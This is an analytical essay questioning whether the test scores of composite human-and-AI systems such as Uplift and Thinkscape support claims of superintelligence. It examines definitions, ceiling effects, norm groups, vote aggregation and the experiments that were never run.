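# Superhuman test scores and claims of superintelligence from composite systems

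## What is claimed, and what superintelligence means

Rosenberg (2025), of the company Unanimous AI, claims that people and AI agents deliberating together over a network could solve problems better than any participant, human or AI. He calls this collective superintelligence. In one experiment, groups of people on the company's Thinkscape platform scored well above typical individuals on an IQ test.

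Thinkscape is a composite system, meaning that its answers come from several parts working together, in this case people and the software that connects them. Other composite systems combine AI models, or models and people. Developers and commentators have called several composite systems superintelligent, or a path to superintelligence, because of their test results. Uplift, which combined people with software and reached the top of a reasoning test, is another example. These claims start from a score that beats nearly all humans and conclude that the system's intellect greatly exceeds that of the best humans, which requires many further assumptions.

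### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

The word owes most of its current meaning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. He left the construction open. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. But he shut out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, he granted, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. (His example: nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

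In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom kept the core of this definition, an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually all domains, and allowed groups to qualify. He distinguished three forms of superintelligence.

- A **speed** superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A **quality** superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent in kind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains it by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals: the system can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice can't.
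- A **collective** superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system.

The three forms are initially good at different things. A collective does best on work that can be divided among its members and done in parallel, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others, so that all three could come to do the same tasks.

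Most claims for composite systems rely on the collective form of superintelligence, if they rely on a definition at all. This form requires a system to outperform every existing cognitive system, including research communities and firms as well as single people, by a wide margin across "many very general domains". Outperforming each of its members is therefore not enough for a group to qualify. Bostrom wrote that any present-day collective would need a very great degree of enhancement to become a collective superintelligence. He also tied the threshold to the early twenty-first century, and remarked that humanity today might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. This makes the term relative, which is a little awkward because a firm that beat every individual human at nearly everything would still not qualify if other firms did about as well.

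*are corporations superintelligent*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, places corporations closer to the collective form than to the other two. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places simultaneously, because such work breaks down into human-sized pieces. It still falls short because Bostrom reserved the term "superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than current human groups. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists some reasons why groups do better than individuals. A large accounting firm prepares more tax returns than one accountant, although output seldom grows in proportion to staff. Teaching someone a task also often takes fewer resources than having them work it out alone. Every competent office makes such gains, so a group should be expected to outperform its average member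 even without superintelligence.

### Google DeepMind's definition

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a similar bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) and describe it more concretely. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They rule out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

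An ASI is compared with the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole population could hypothetically do, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. The report gives the example of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Fixing the year matters because people with better tools can do more, and without a fixed date they could in principle match any ASI by first building one.

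Behind this informal description stands a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as grounding rather than as something to compute. For an agent $\pi$ it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ runs over all computable tasks, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in task $\mu$ (at most 1), and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks get more weight. Nobody can calculate the sum, because there is no general procedure for finding $K$. Perfect performance on one task adds at most that task's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so an agent gets a high total only by doing well on many tasks.

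This definition does not put composite systems at a disadvantage. The report allows that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances of a model running in parallel, and it compares every candidate with human collectives so that it need not decide where an individual ends and a group begins. It also considers a stricter definition, under which a system counts as an ASI only if it does practically as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. A system that needs its human members to reach its score would fail that test. The report does not adopt this definition, partly because it might set a much higher bar. It also concedes that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. The lower limit of the term is therefore imprecise, but a system must have broad abilities to qualify.

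### How companies used the word in 2026

Businesses used the term much more loosely. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, an opinion piece from November 2026, discussed a CNBC report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX had begun to say "superintelligence" instead of "AI" on their earnings calls. SpaceX now has a business segment called Super Intelligence, which rents out computing capacity and operates the company's AI model Grok, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*. In another Asianet Newsable piece, *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*, Zuckerberg describes Meta's Muse models as the way to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone".

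A segment name or a slogan isn't a testable claim. Musk went further in November 2026 and declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) correctly noted that there is no universally agreed threshold, which makes it easy to apply a broad word to a narrow achievement. Some uses of the word are still better than others. Bostrom's definitions and DeepMind's differ in detail, but each requires superiority across nearly the whole range of cognitive work, and a single test covers a small part of that range.

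### Four kinds of composite system

Some composite systems, such as Thinkscape, consist of **people joined by software**. A large group can't hold one conversation, but if it is split into subgroups, anyone who listens in on a neighbouring subgroup loses track of their own. In Big Think, Rosenberg describes his solution, an AI agent he calls a conversational surrogate. Surrogates carry people's points from one subgroup to another and, by his account, add no information of their own.

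**People and AI mixed.** AI models contribute content alongside people, or people correct and steer what a model produces. Uplift and Rosenberg's proposed groups of human experts and AI agents are examples. It is harder to tell where an answer came from in these systems, because a good idea may have started with a person or a model.

**One model in a harness.** A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and manages its context (the information it has at each step). It may also sample and select answers. For example, a harness might ask a model the same question forty times and return the most common answer. The model produced forty answers, but the user sees only one and may well think of it as the model's answer.

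In **a swarm of agents**, many AI agents work in parallel on one task and exchange messages or results. Genewein and colleagues mention tournaments in which agents compare hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs as one of AI's current feats. They also treat large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI, alongside scaling up existing methods, new paradigms and AI that improves AI.

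The borders are not sharp. A harness that starts several copies of a model and lets them argue is already a small swarm.

### Norm groups, percentiles and the IQ scale

An IQ score shows how a person ranks against a norm group, a sample of people whose results define what each score means. The test publisher gives this group the test, then sets its average score at 100 and its standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average) at 15. A person's percentile is the share of the norm group that scored lower.

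Take an invented test with 30 questions and a norm group of 2,000 adults. On average they answer 18 questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 4, and the scores follow the usual bell curve. For someone with $x$ correct answers,

$$\text{IQ}=100+15\times\frac{x-18}{4}$$

A person with 22 correct answers gets an IQ of 115, at about the 84th percentile. With 26 correct answers the IQ is 130, at about the 98th percentile. With all 30 it is 145, higher than about 99.9 per cent of the norm group.

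That last figure is less impressive than it looks. If the norm group were a fair sample of humanity, about eleven million living people would do as well or better, so a system at 145 would be far from exceeding the best human performance. The test also cannot give a score above 145, so a person who could have answered 30 much harder questions gets the same score as one who only just managed the last item. Perhaps two or three of the 2,000 people in the norm group scored that high, so there is very little data behind the score of 145 itself.

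Norms also go out of date. In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) mentions the Flynn effect, a claimed rise in IQ results over the decades that would force publishers to keep recalibrating their tests, and adds that the effect is widely disputed. Whether or not the effect is real, an IQ compares a test-taker with particular people at a particular time. The 2,000 adults in the example each took the test alone. The formula would also convert 30 correct answers from a committee or a program into an IQ of 145, but the norm group included no committees or programs.

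### The argument in five premises

The inference from a score to superintelligence, with its steps written out, looks like this:

1. The system scored above nearly all humans on the test.
2. The test can register ability far above the human range.
3. The score means for this system what it means for a person.
4. The score reflects the system's own thinking, and not that of its human members, the selection of its answers or the size of its budget.
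5. The ability extends across domains.

Therefore the system is superintelligent.

This is a fairly charitable reconstruction, since people who make the claim often give only the score and the conclusion. The premises can fail independently, so evidence for one does little to support the others. The 30-question test cannot give a score above 145, no matter who takes it or how honestly they got their answers. Even on a test with no upper limit, a program whose training data included the questions could get a score that meant something quite different from the same score in a person. And even on a test with no other flaws, part of the harness's result might come from asking forty times.

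AlphaGo meets most of the criteria on the list. It beat the best human players at Go, a game that leaves plenty of room above their level, and it chose its own moves. But it lacks breadth, which is enough for Genewein and colleagues to rule it out. A person's test score gives some information about breadth, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency in a statistical factor called the general factor, or *g*. Whether anything similar holds for a composite system is a separate empirical question. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay by a critic of Bostrom's book, notes that "intelligence" can mean either a large set of separate skills or a single quantity like IQ. An argument from a test score to superiority in every domain has to treat intelligence as a single quantity when interpreting the score, then as a large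 set of skills when drawing the conclusion.

If a premise fails, the score no longer supports the conclusion. The system may still be superintelligent, since the test can't rule that out. It may also be very capable or dangerous without being superintelligent. AlphaGo, for example, beat the best human Go players but was not a superintelligence.

The premise about the system's own thinking needs more care for groups, because in a system of people joined by software, the members' thinking is the system's thinking. Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence allows for this, so it would be unfair to mark such a system down because humans supplied the ideas. But anyone who counts the members as part of the system also has to compare it with other collectives, including the same people organised in a simpler way, such as taking a vote or giving the test to the strongest member. The table of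 norms for individuals doesn't cover these collectives.

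## Uplift: people and software at the top of a reasoning test

Uplift combined an experimental AI program with human volunteers and staff. AGI Laboratory, a group of researchers and engineers founded in 2016, ran the project from mid-2019 to January 2022. The developers, led by David Kelley, called this kind of system a mediated artificial superintelligence, or mASI. They gave an early version a short reasoning test that individuals and a human team also took. The mASI reached the top of the scale, and the developers described its result as too high to score.

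*Preliminary Mediated Artificial Superintelligence Study, Experimental Framework, and Definitions* (Kelley, Twyman and Dambrot, 2019) set out how to study the system. Its title used the word "superintelligence" before there were any results. "Mediated" means that people stand between the software and its output.

By 2021 people were making much larger claims for the project. Mind Matters' *Can Uplift, a “Hive Mind” Chatbot, Solve Your Business Problems?* quotes a text that offered such systems to companies. The text cited Kelley's preliminary studies and claimed that collective intelligence systems supported by AI "outperform human intellect across the board". Yet it treated human-level machine minds, and a superintelligent "hive" mind built with them, as still to come.

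### How the system worked

Kelley built the mASI on his Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM), a cognitive architecture, or plan for how the parts of an artificial mind fit together. ICOM borrows from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which many processes in the brain compete for attention and the winner becomes available to all the others. ICOM also attaches emotional values to ideas, and those values affect which idea wins.

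In the mediated version, people did much of the work of giving ideas their context and value. One round went roughly like this:

1. Something arrives, such as an email or a test question, and the software forms candidate thoughts about it. A "thought" here is a piece of data, a small network of linked concepts.
2. The software shows a candidate to human mediators in an app. They attach context to it (facts, associations, explanations) and judgements, including how they feel about the idea.
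3. A graph database stores the candidate with everything the mediators added. This kind of database keeps the links between items as well as the items, so the software can later retrieve an idea along with its neighbours.
4. The software weighs the candidates and selects one, which becomes a reply or some other action.

Suppose someone asks the system whether a town should build a second bridge. One mediator adds that the old bridge floods every spring, another adds that the town is nearly bankrupt, and both rate the proposal. The software then selects a reply that recommends raising the old bridge, but the two facts that make this reply sensible came from people.

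The database complicates this further because it keeps what the mediators contributed. If a similar question comes up a month later, the software might answer it well without a mediator, using reasoning that a person supplied the first time. Observing who takes part in a test would therefore not be enough to tell whose thinking produced an answer.

Later versions also used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to turn material from the graph into English prose. The developers regarded GPT-3 as a translator for thoughts that the rest of the system had already formed. It may have done more than translate, since a language model that expands a few linked concepts into paragraphs can easily add new ideas. But the study predates GPT-3, so GPT-3 can't have contributed to the reasoning score.

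### The reasoning test

The test was the University of California Matrix Reasoning Task (UCMRT). Each problem shows a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker works out the pattern and picks the missing figure from eight options. *Unicorn, Hare, or Tortoise?*, a study of memory training, describes the test as having 23 problems and a ten-minute limit, which allows about 26 seconds per problem. Someone who guessed every time would get about three right.

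Psychologists use the task as a quick measure of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned facts. *Unicorn, Hare, or Tortoise?* used the share of correct answers as one predictor of how well people would do in training. *Investigating the Role of Individual Differences in Adherence to Cognitive Training* describes the same format and says that participants first practised on sample problems with feedback. The test is useful in these studies because ordinary people get different scores on it.

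Kelley's study compared thirty or more individuals who took the test alone, a team of mostly teenage boys who took it together without the software, and the mASI with its mediators. The developers called the mASI's result too high to score.

Including a team was a good idea, because pooling several people's answers can raise a score by itself, and a comparison with individuals alone would have revealed very little about the software. But this team lacked the software and also consisted of different people from those in the mASI. If the mediators were adults who did this sort of puzzle for fun, they might have beaten the teenagers without any software.

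The text that Mind Matters quotes makes the comparison sound more impressive. It says that a group of average people using a system like the mASI outpaced a team of highly intelligent people who had trained together. Supporting that claim requires knowing how able the members of each group were before they had any software. Scores from a test that each mediator took alone would have helped a great deal.

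The developers' account leaves out several other facts:

- **The number of runs.** One full score could be luck or an unusually good day, and ten would be much harder to dismiss.
- **Who the mediators were.** People who had worked on the project might have known the test already, or helped to choose it.
- **Whether the mediators saw the problems.** This matters most. A mediator who can see the grid and the eight options can solve the problem and attach the answer as "context".

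The mASI may also have had more time than the individuals. When AGI Laboratory later described its plans to rebuild the system, one aim was for it to operate in real time, which suggests that Uplift didn't. A system that passes each candidate thought to people and waits for their comments would have trouble finishing 23 problems in ten minutes. If the mASI had longer, its score isn't comparable with the individuals' scores, since many people who run out of time at problem 18 could solve the remaining five if given longer.

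The group's framework paper appeared in the proceedings of BICA 2019, a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures. Kelley and Twyman (2020) published related work, *Biasing in an Independent Core Observer Model Artificial General Intelligence Cognitive Architecture*, in the journal *Procedia Computer Science*. Publication makes the project easier to trace, but it doesn't show what the mediators saw.

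### Why a full score says so little

Like the invented 30-question test, the UCMRT can't measure differences in ability beyond a full score, a limit psychologists call a ceiling effect. A score of 23 out of 23 can be recorded like any other, and some people are capable of it, so "too high to score" misleadingly suggests a measurement far above the human range.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 23 problems are equally hard and that a test-taker solves each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of a full score is

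$$P(\text{23 out of 23})=p^{23}$$

With $p=0.90$ this is about 9 per cent, with $p=0.97$ about 50 per cent, and with $p=0.99$ about 79 per cent. An infallible system gets a full score every time, which is only about twice as often as a person who solves 97 per cent of such problems. Anyone who thought before seeing a full score that such a person was a thousand times more likely than an infallible system to be the explanation should still think it about five hundred times more likely afterwards.

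If the system got full scores on ten versions of the test, each with fresh problems, the person at 97 per cent would match that less than once in a thousand attempts. This would show that the system was more reliable than that person on problems of this difficulty, but not that it could solve any problem the person couldn't, because the test contains none.

The developers conceded that the test was not designed for superintelligent ability and that the mASI was not a standalone system. Given the first concession, they can no longer assume that the test can register ability far above the human range. The result is therefore as compatible with one clever mediator as it is with superintelligence.

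The test was also narrow, and even a much harder set of matrix puzzles would have tested the mASI only on matrix puzzles. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad abilities in other areas. It also argues that an obvious error doesn't by itself prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

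### The conversations and the consciousness scale

Besides puzzles, the developers used Turing-style conversations, in which people judge whether the replies seem to come from a human. They also used a scale devised by Harry Porter, on which an AI system can score up to 133 points for signs of consciousness.

Neither of these has an answer key, so a person has to decide how human a reply seems or how many points a behaviour deserves, and the result depends heavily on who judges. An evaluator who had spent months on Uplift would bring a lot of expectations. Outside raters would be better, ideally ones who read unlabelled transcripts from the mASI, from people and from a simple chatbot.

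But even perfect raters would have difficulty with the mASI, because it had human mediators behind its replies by design. The Turing test is interesting because no human is supposed to be behind the machine. If a mediator's remark about loneliness reaches the final text, a rater who finds it convincingly human is correct. The Porter scale has the same problem, because a system that includes several conscious people will tend to show signs of consciousness. Neither Bostrom's nor Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence includes consciousness, so even a full 133 points would not have supplied the evidence that the reasoning test failed to provide.

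### Holloway's "Soylent AI" objection

In 2021 Mind Matters asked the commentator Eric Holloway about Uplift. He said he found it very hard to work out what the system was, but that people clearly played a significant part in it. He called it a variant of "Soylent AI", after *Soylent Green*, a 1973 film in which a popular food turns out to be made of people. He argued that a person who reviews the prompts can guide the software to the right part of its knowledge graph and perhaps adjust the response, so it is no surprise that the replies are more coherent than those of a fully automatic system.

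Holloway described what a mediator could do, but he had no logs of what mediators actually did. The outlet also has a position on the subject, since the centre that runs it promotes the idea of human exceptionalism. Still, he hardly needed logs on this point, because the developers said openly that people added context and judgements. It is up to the developers to support any claim that the software did the hard part.

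They replied that the collective is the system, so asking which part of Uplift did the thinking would be like asking which accountant is the accounting firm. Holloway had anticipated a similar argument, saying that people who believe humans are themselves algorithms see no clear border between the human and the AI. But the reply doesn't depend on that belief. Anyone can count the people as part of the system, whatever they think about minds, and Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence allows for this.

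I think the reply succeeds, at a price.

If the mediators belong to the system, the developers can fairly claim that a group of people working with the software did very well on the test, but they can't also credit the ability to a machine. The project's blog nevertheless described Uplift as something other than a group of people, calling it "a machine intelligence" and reporting its statement that it deserved legal rights.

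Holloway's objection also needs evidence, which he lacked when he made the same charge against GPT-3 in Mind Matters' *Soylent AI is…people!* (2022), a case with no Uplift software or mediators involved. GPT-3 seemed to understand his questions but made slips in logic, such as replying that a nuclear-powered car would not drive if it was out of gas. That struck him as more typical of a human than of a machine, so he asked whether an AI or humans were answering. GPT-3 replied that humans were. When he asked further questions, it described a team of unpaid people who picked from prewritten responses and adjusted them by hand.

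This is very poor evidence. GPT-3 produces text that plausibly continues a conversation, and many of Holloway's questions already contained the answer he was looking for. The replies also contradicted each other. For example, GPT-3 answered a string of question marks by writing that it would not respond. Holloway found nothing on OpenAI's website about people writing the replies, yet he proposed as a general principle that whenever an AI system shows understanding, a human somewhere in the system supplies it. Under that principle, no test result could count in a machine's favour. People can now have the same sort of conversation with a language model running on a computer with no internet connection, where nobody else could be typing the answers.

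Unlike in the other case, Uplift's developers documented its mediators. The design is therefore known to include them, but how much of the score they produced is still unknown. An experiment could measure their contribution.

### The missing experiments

In an ablation, an experimenter removes one part of a system to see how much the system's performance depended on it. The useful comparisons for the mASI need little beyond the people and software already involved.

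| Who takes the test | What the result would reveal |
|---|---|
| The mediators alone, each working separately | Whether one of them could already reach the mASI's score |
| The software alone, with no new human input | How much it can solve from its own processing and its stored material |
| The same mediators with an ordinary chat tool | Whether the mASI software adds anything to plain discussion |
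| The full mASI | The score to explain |

The chat-tool comparison is the most informative because the same people cooperate in both cases, so any remaining difference comes from the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mediators average 15 working alone, 19 with a chat tool and 23 with the mASI. Discussion would then account for four of the eight extra points and Kelley's software for the other four. If they also averaged 23 with the chat tool, the test would provide no evidence that the software helped.

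The software-only test is easier to misread. The developers had already said that the system was not standalone, so it might well score about three, the same as guessing. That would show that the system needs its mediators, but not that they do all the reasoning. The experimenters would also have to run this test twice, once with the full database and once with a copy that leaves out everything the mediators contributed. Otherwise, someone could mistake old human answers for the software's own.

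The experimenters could also test Holloway's suspicion directly by hiding the grids and answer options from the mediators and letting them comment only on the software's candidate thoughts. If the score stayed high, the mediators could not simply have solved the puzzles and passed the answers along.

All of these comparisons need the same time limit for everyone and fresh problems each time, because people improve with practice. They also need a harder test than the UCMRT, on which several of the arrangements might reach the maximum score of 23, hiding the differences the experiment was meant to find.

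AGI Laboratory did plan a comparison of groups in another field, electronic governance. The four-page *E-governance Experimental Framework Using a Mediated Artificial Superintelligence (mASI) System Research Study* (2021) outlines a study of how well different methods perform and whether software built on the mASI design could improve them. That study would not have shown where the reasoning score came from.

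### What became of the project

The final milestone AGI Laboratory lists for Uplift is a 13-page policy report for a small country, which covered more than half a dozen domains and cited its sources. In some ways this is better evidence of breadth than a matrix test, because policy advice draws on many kinds of knowledge and has no maximum score. But consultants routinely write such reports. To judge this one, a reader would want experts to compare it blind with one the same mediators wrote without the software. The attribution problem is also worse here, because by then the system could combine human contributions, years of stored material and GPT-3's prose.

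After Uplift closed in January 2022, AGI Laboratory began to rebuild the system under the name Norn. The new version was meant to grow with demand, operate in real time and include nearly three years' worth of planned improvements. It also incorporated a component that a member of the group owned and had spent ten years developing. The laboratory said major financial firms had already tested and deployed this component. It announced Norn as it entered a funding round, and kept Uplift's documentation online for review.

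## Thinkscape: scoring a group on a scale made for individuals

Thinkscape's test result is much better documented than Uplift's. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) gave IQ questions to groups of about 35 people. Their paper, *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, reports the scores, the formula that converted them to IQs, and a simulated vote for comparison. The groups averaged an IQ of 128, in the 97th percentile. Three of the four authors worked at Unanimous AI, which makes Thinkscape, and the fourth at Carnegie Mellon University.

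The arithmetic behind the score of 128 is correct, but the same formula gives 115 to a simulated vote among people who never spoke to each other. About half of the 28-point gain therefore doesn't require conversation.

### How 35 people held one conversation

Conversation works best among four to seven people. Rosenberg says that once a group reaches ten or twelve, each person waits so long for a turn that the discussion becomes a series of monologues. Thinkscape therefore split each group of 35 into seven subgroups of five, each with its own text chat and a conversational surrogate, an AI agent that carries points between subgroups.

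While people typed, the software estimated how strongly they supported each of the eight answer options, so firm opinions counted for more than hesitant ones. When time ran out, it took the option with the strongest support as the group's answer, without anyone casting a vote.

The questions came from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of 36 puzzles in the same format as the test Uplift took. Groups had up to four minutes per question. A commercial supplier recruited the participants, who received a small fee. Another 35 people took the test alone in an online survey, and the researchers excluded anyone whose answers or timing suggested random guessing or cheating.

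On one question that the researchers show in detail, a wrong answer led at first. The correct answer overtook it after 62 seconds, fell back, and then stayed ahead after 106 seconds. A vote at the start would have picked the wrong answer, so discussion can correct an error that counting initial votes can't. But this was one question in one group, and the researchers chose which example to print.

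Rosenberg says that the agents add nothing of their own, but a language model that rewords a muddled remark may well improve it, and the score would then partly reflect the model's ability. Thinkscape stores every assertion that participants make, so Unanimous AI, or an outside reader with access to those records, could count how often an agent's message contained an argument that no person had typed.

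### From 80.5 per cent to 128

The people who took the test alone answered 45.7 per cent of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points. The Thinkscape groups averaged 80.5 per cent, or about 29 of the 36 questions. Rosenberg and colleagues put these figures into the standard IQ formula:

$$100+15\times\frac{80.5-45.7}{18.6}\approx 128$$

Their simulated vote scored 64.1 per cent, which the formula converts in the same way:

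$$100+15\times\frac{64.1-45.7}{18.6}\approx 115$$

| Who answered | Correct | IQ by this formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average person alone | 45.7% | 100 |
| Simulated vote of isolated people | 64.1% | 115 |
| Average Thinkscape group | 80.5% | 128 |
| Anyone with a perfect score | 100% | 144 |

The last row shows the highest possible score. If a group of ten thousand experts got every question right, the formula would give it 144, a score that about one person in six hundred reaches on the bell curve. The test therefore can't measure an ability far above the human range, however large the group is.

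The 128 is also less precise than it looks. The researchers set the average score of their own 35 survey-takers at 100 and used the spread of those 35 scores as the unit of measurement, instead of using the test publisher's norms. With so small a sample, the true standard deviation of test scores could plausibly be between 15 and 24 points. That uncertainty alone would put the groups' IQ between about 121 and 135.

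Rosenberg and colleagues don't report how many groups took the test or how much the groups' scores varied, in either the preprint or the ICEIS 2024 conference proceedings. They report that the difference from individuals was highly significant (*p* < 0.001), but they compared accuracy question by question. This makes it unlikely that a few lucky questions produced the gap, but it can't show whether the next group of 35 would score 80 per cent or 65.

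### Why pooling answers raises a score

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved a theorem about majority votes that explains much of what happens when people pool their answers. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people answer a question with two options, each is right with probability $p$, and they decide independently. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

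If $p$ is above one half, this chance rises towards certainty as the group grows. With 35 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 89 per cent of the time. The group does better without any member becoming cleverer, because different people get different questions wrong and the others often outvote them.

The theorem also implies that a large group can do much worse than its members on a question with a tempting wrong answer. If each of the 35 is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 11 per cent of the time.

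Pooling also fails when people make the same mistakes. If everyone is right 70 per cent of the time on two thirds of the questions, but only 40 per cent of the time on the rest because they contain a trap, the average person is still right 60 per cent of the time, as before. But the majority of 35 now gets only about 70 per cent of the questions right, because it gets nearly all the trap questions wrong. *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023) lists the usual conditions for a wise crowd: opinions must be diverse, and each person must decide alone from their own knowledge. People who consult their neighbours may start to copy them.

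Raven's puzzles have eight options, so the right answer can win a vote even when most people get it wrong. On the harder half of the test, individuals were right only 29.5 per cent of the time. If their wrong answers had spread evenly over the other seven options, each wrong option would have drawn about 10 per cent of the votes, and a single vote of 35 people would have picked the right answer about nine times in ten. The simulated vote scored only 64.1 per cent on the whole test, which suggests that people often chose the same wrong option. For example, many people will choose a figure that fits the rows but not the columns.

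### How much the conversation added

Thinkscape scored 13 IQ points higher than the simulated vote, but the vote was a slightly weak baseline. The researchers simulated it by drawing people at random from the survey-takers and sorting them into six subgroups of five or six. They took the most popular answer in each subgroup, then the most popular answer across subgroups, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times.

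Voting in two stages loses information, because a subgroup that splits three to two counts as much in the second round as one that is unanimous. In the two-option example, with people who are right 60 per cent of the time, a subgroup of five is right about 68 per cent of the time. Seven such subgroups voting together are right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for a single vote of the same 35 people.

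The researchers could have counted a single vote from the same survey data. The nearest evidence comes from *Crowd IQ* (2024), which scored 300 random crowds at each size. The crowds' IQ rose quickly with size at first, then levelled off at about 115 once they had about 14 people. A single vote of Rosenberg's participants might do a little better than the two-stage version, but it probably wouldn't reach 128.

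So something in Thinkscape most likely did help. But Thinkscape differed from the vote in at least three ways: people discussed the puzzles within their subgroups, agents carried points between subgroups, and the software weighted opinions by conviction. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to learn whether the gain came from the subgroups or from the agents, but their simulated subgroups never talked, so the simulation can't separate the effect of five people chatting from the effect of the AI that connected them.

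Five people chatting might account for a lot. A matrix puzzle has a right answer that people can often recognise once someone explains it, so a subgroup may need only one member who sees the pattern. On the harder half of the test, where individuals scored 29.5 per cent, suppose that a fraction $s$ of people truly solve a puzzle and everyone else guesses among eight options. Then $s+(1-s)/8=0.295$, which gives $s\approx0.19$. If a group of five always adopts a member's solution when there is one and guesses otherwise, its expected score is

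$$1-(1-s)^5+\frac{(1-s)^5}{8}\approx 0.70$$

The Thinkscape groups scored 70.1 per cent on these questions. The close match is partly luck, and the calculation tends to overstate the score of the five because it treats all the puzzles as equally hard and all the people as equally able. Even so, it is quite possible that one subgroup with no AI agent would have come close to the full group of 35.

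Experimental evidence also supports using unconnected subgroups. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), a live audience of 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in small groups. The average of the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the initial individual answers. The groups stayed independent of one another and used no AI agents. Estimating a height isn't the same as solving a puzzle, but the result gives a specific reason to test Thinkscape with its agents switched off. The agents might spread a good argument to all seven subgroups, but they might also spread a persuasive mistake, in which case the subgroups would no longer be making separate attempts.

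*Swarm Intelligence Amplifies the IQ of Collaborating Teams* (2019), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, Willcox and Rosenberg, had a cleaner comparison in one respect, because it tested the same people alone, by vote and together. Five groups of six to ten people answered six questions together by dragging virtual magnets, which pulled a puck on the screen towards one of the answers. They averaged 53.7 per cent alone, 56.7 per cent by vote and 76.7 per cent with the puck, or IQs of 100, 102 and 114. The groups used the puck after taking the test alone, so practice may have helped them. The researchers also marked every tied vote as wrong.

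The 2024 paper compares that 14-point gain with Thinkscape's 28 and attributes the difference to conversation, but the two numbers come from different scales. The 2019 study used Raven's Standard matrices, although the 2024 paper calls them Advanced. Under the 2019 study's formula, six correct answers out of six would have given an IQ of about 128, so the earlier groups could have matched Thinkscape's gain only with a perfect score.

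### The wrong norm group

About three people in a hundred have an IQ of 128 or higher. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that about the same share of individuals would match or beat their Thinkscape groups, which averaged 128. That is correct as a statement about individuals, but a random group of 35 people contains, on average, one person at that level. If scores follow the bell curve, the expected highest IQ in a group of 35 is about 132, slightly above the Thinkscape average.

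In the actual survey, none of the 35 individuals scored as high as the average group. This only modestly favours Thinkscape, because it would happen by chance in about one sample in three. The people in the Thinkscape groups never took the test alone, so nobody knows whether any group beat its own best member. Rosenberg himself sets that standard, writing that collective intelligence should aim to outperform all participants and not just the median one. A vote seems unlikely to beat the best member of a big crowd. In *Crowd IQ*, the crowd's score stayed at around 115 to 120 as the crowd grew, while the chance of including someone with an extreme score kept rising.

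The choice of individuals also matters. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave the same Raven's test to 210 Australian psychology students. Each student did the 18 odd-numbered puzzles alone, then the 18 even-numbered ones with a partner, usually a stranger. Partners sat side by side, talked, and had to agree on an answer. The students averaged 68.9 per cent alone and 79.5 per cent in pairs.

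Two students in conversation thus scored almost the same as 35 people on Thinkscape. The students were better at the test to begin with, so this doesn't show that Thinkscape adds nothing. It does show how ordinary a score of 80.5 per cent is in another population. With these students as the norm group, the same score would give an IQ of at most about 111. (The published standard deviation, 15.7 points, describes the averages of two students. Single students vary more, which would lower the figure.)

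The norm group could also consist of other groups. A publisher could test a thousand Thinkscape groups of 35 people and set their average IQ at 100. That scale would help identify unusually good groups, and nobody would be tempted to compare a group's score with an individual's.

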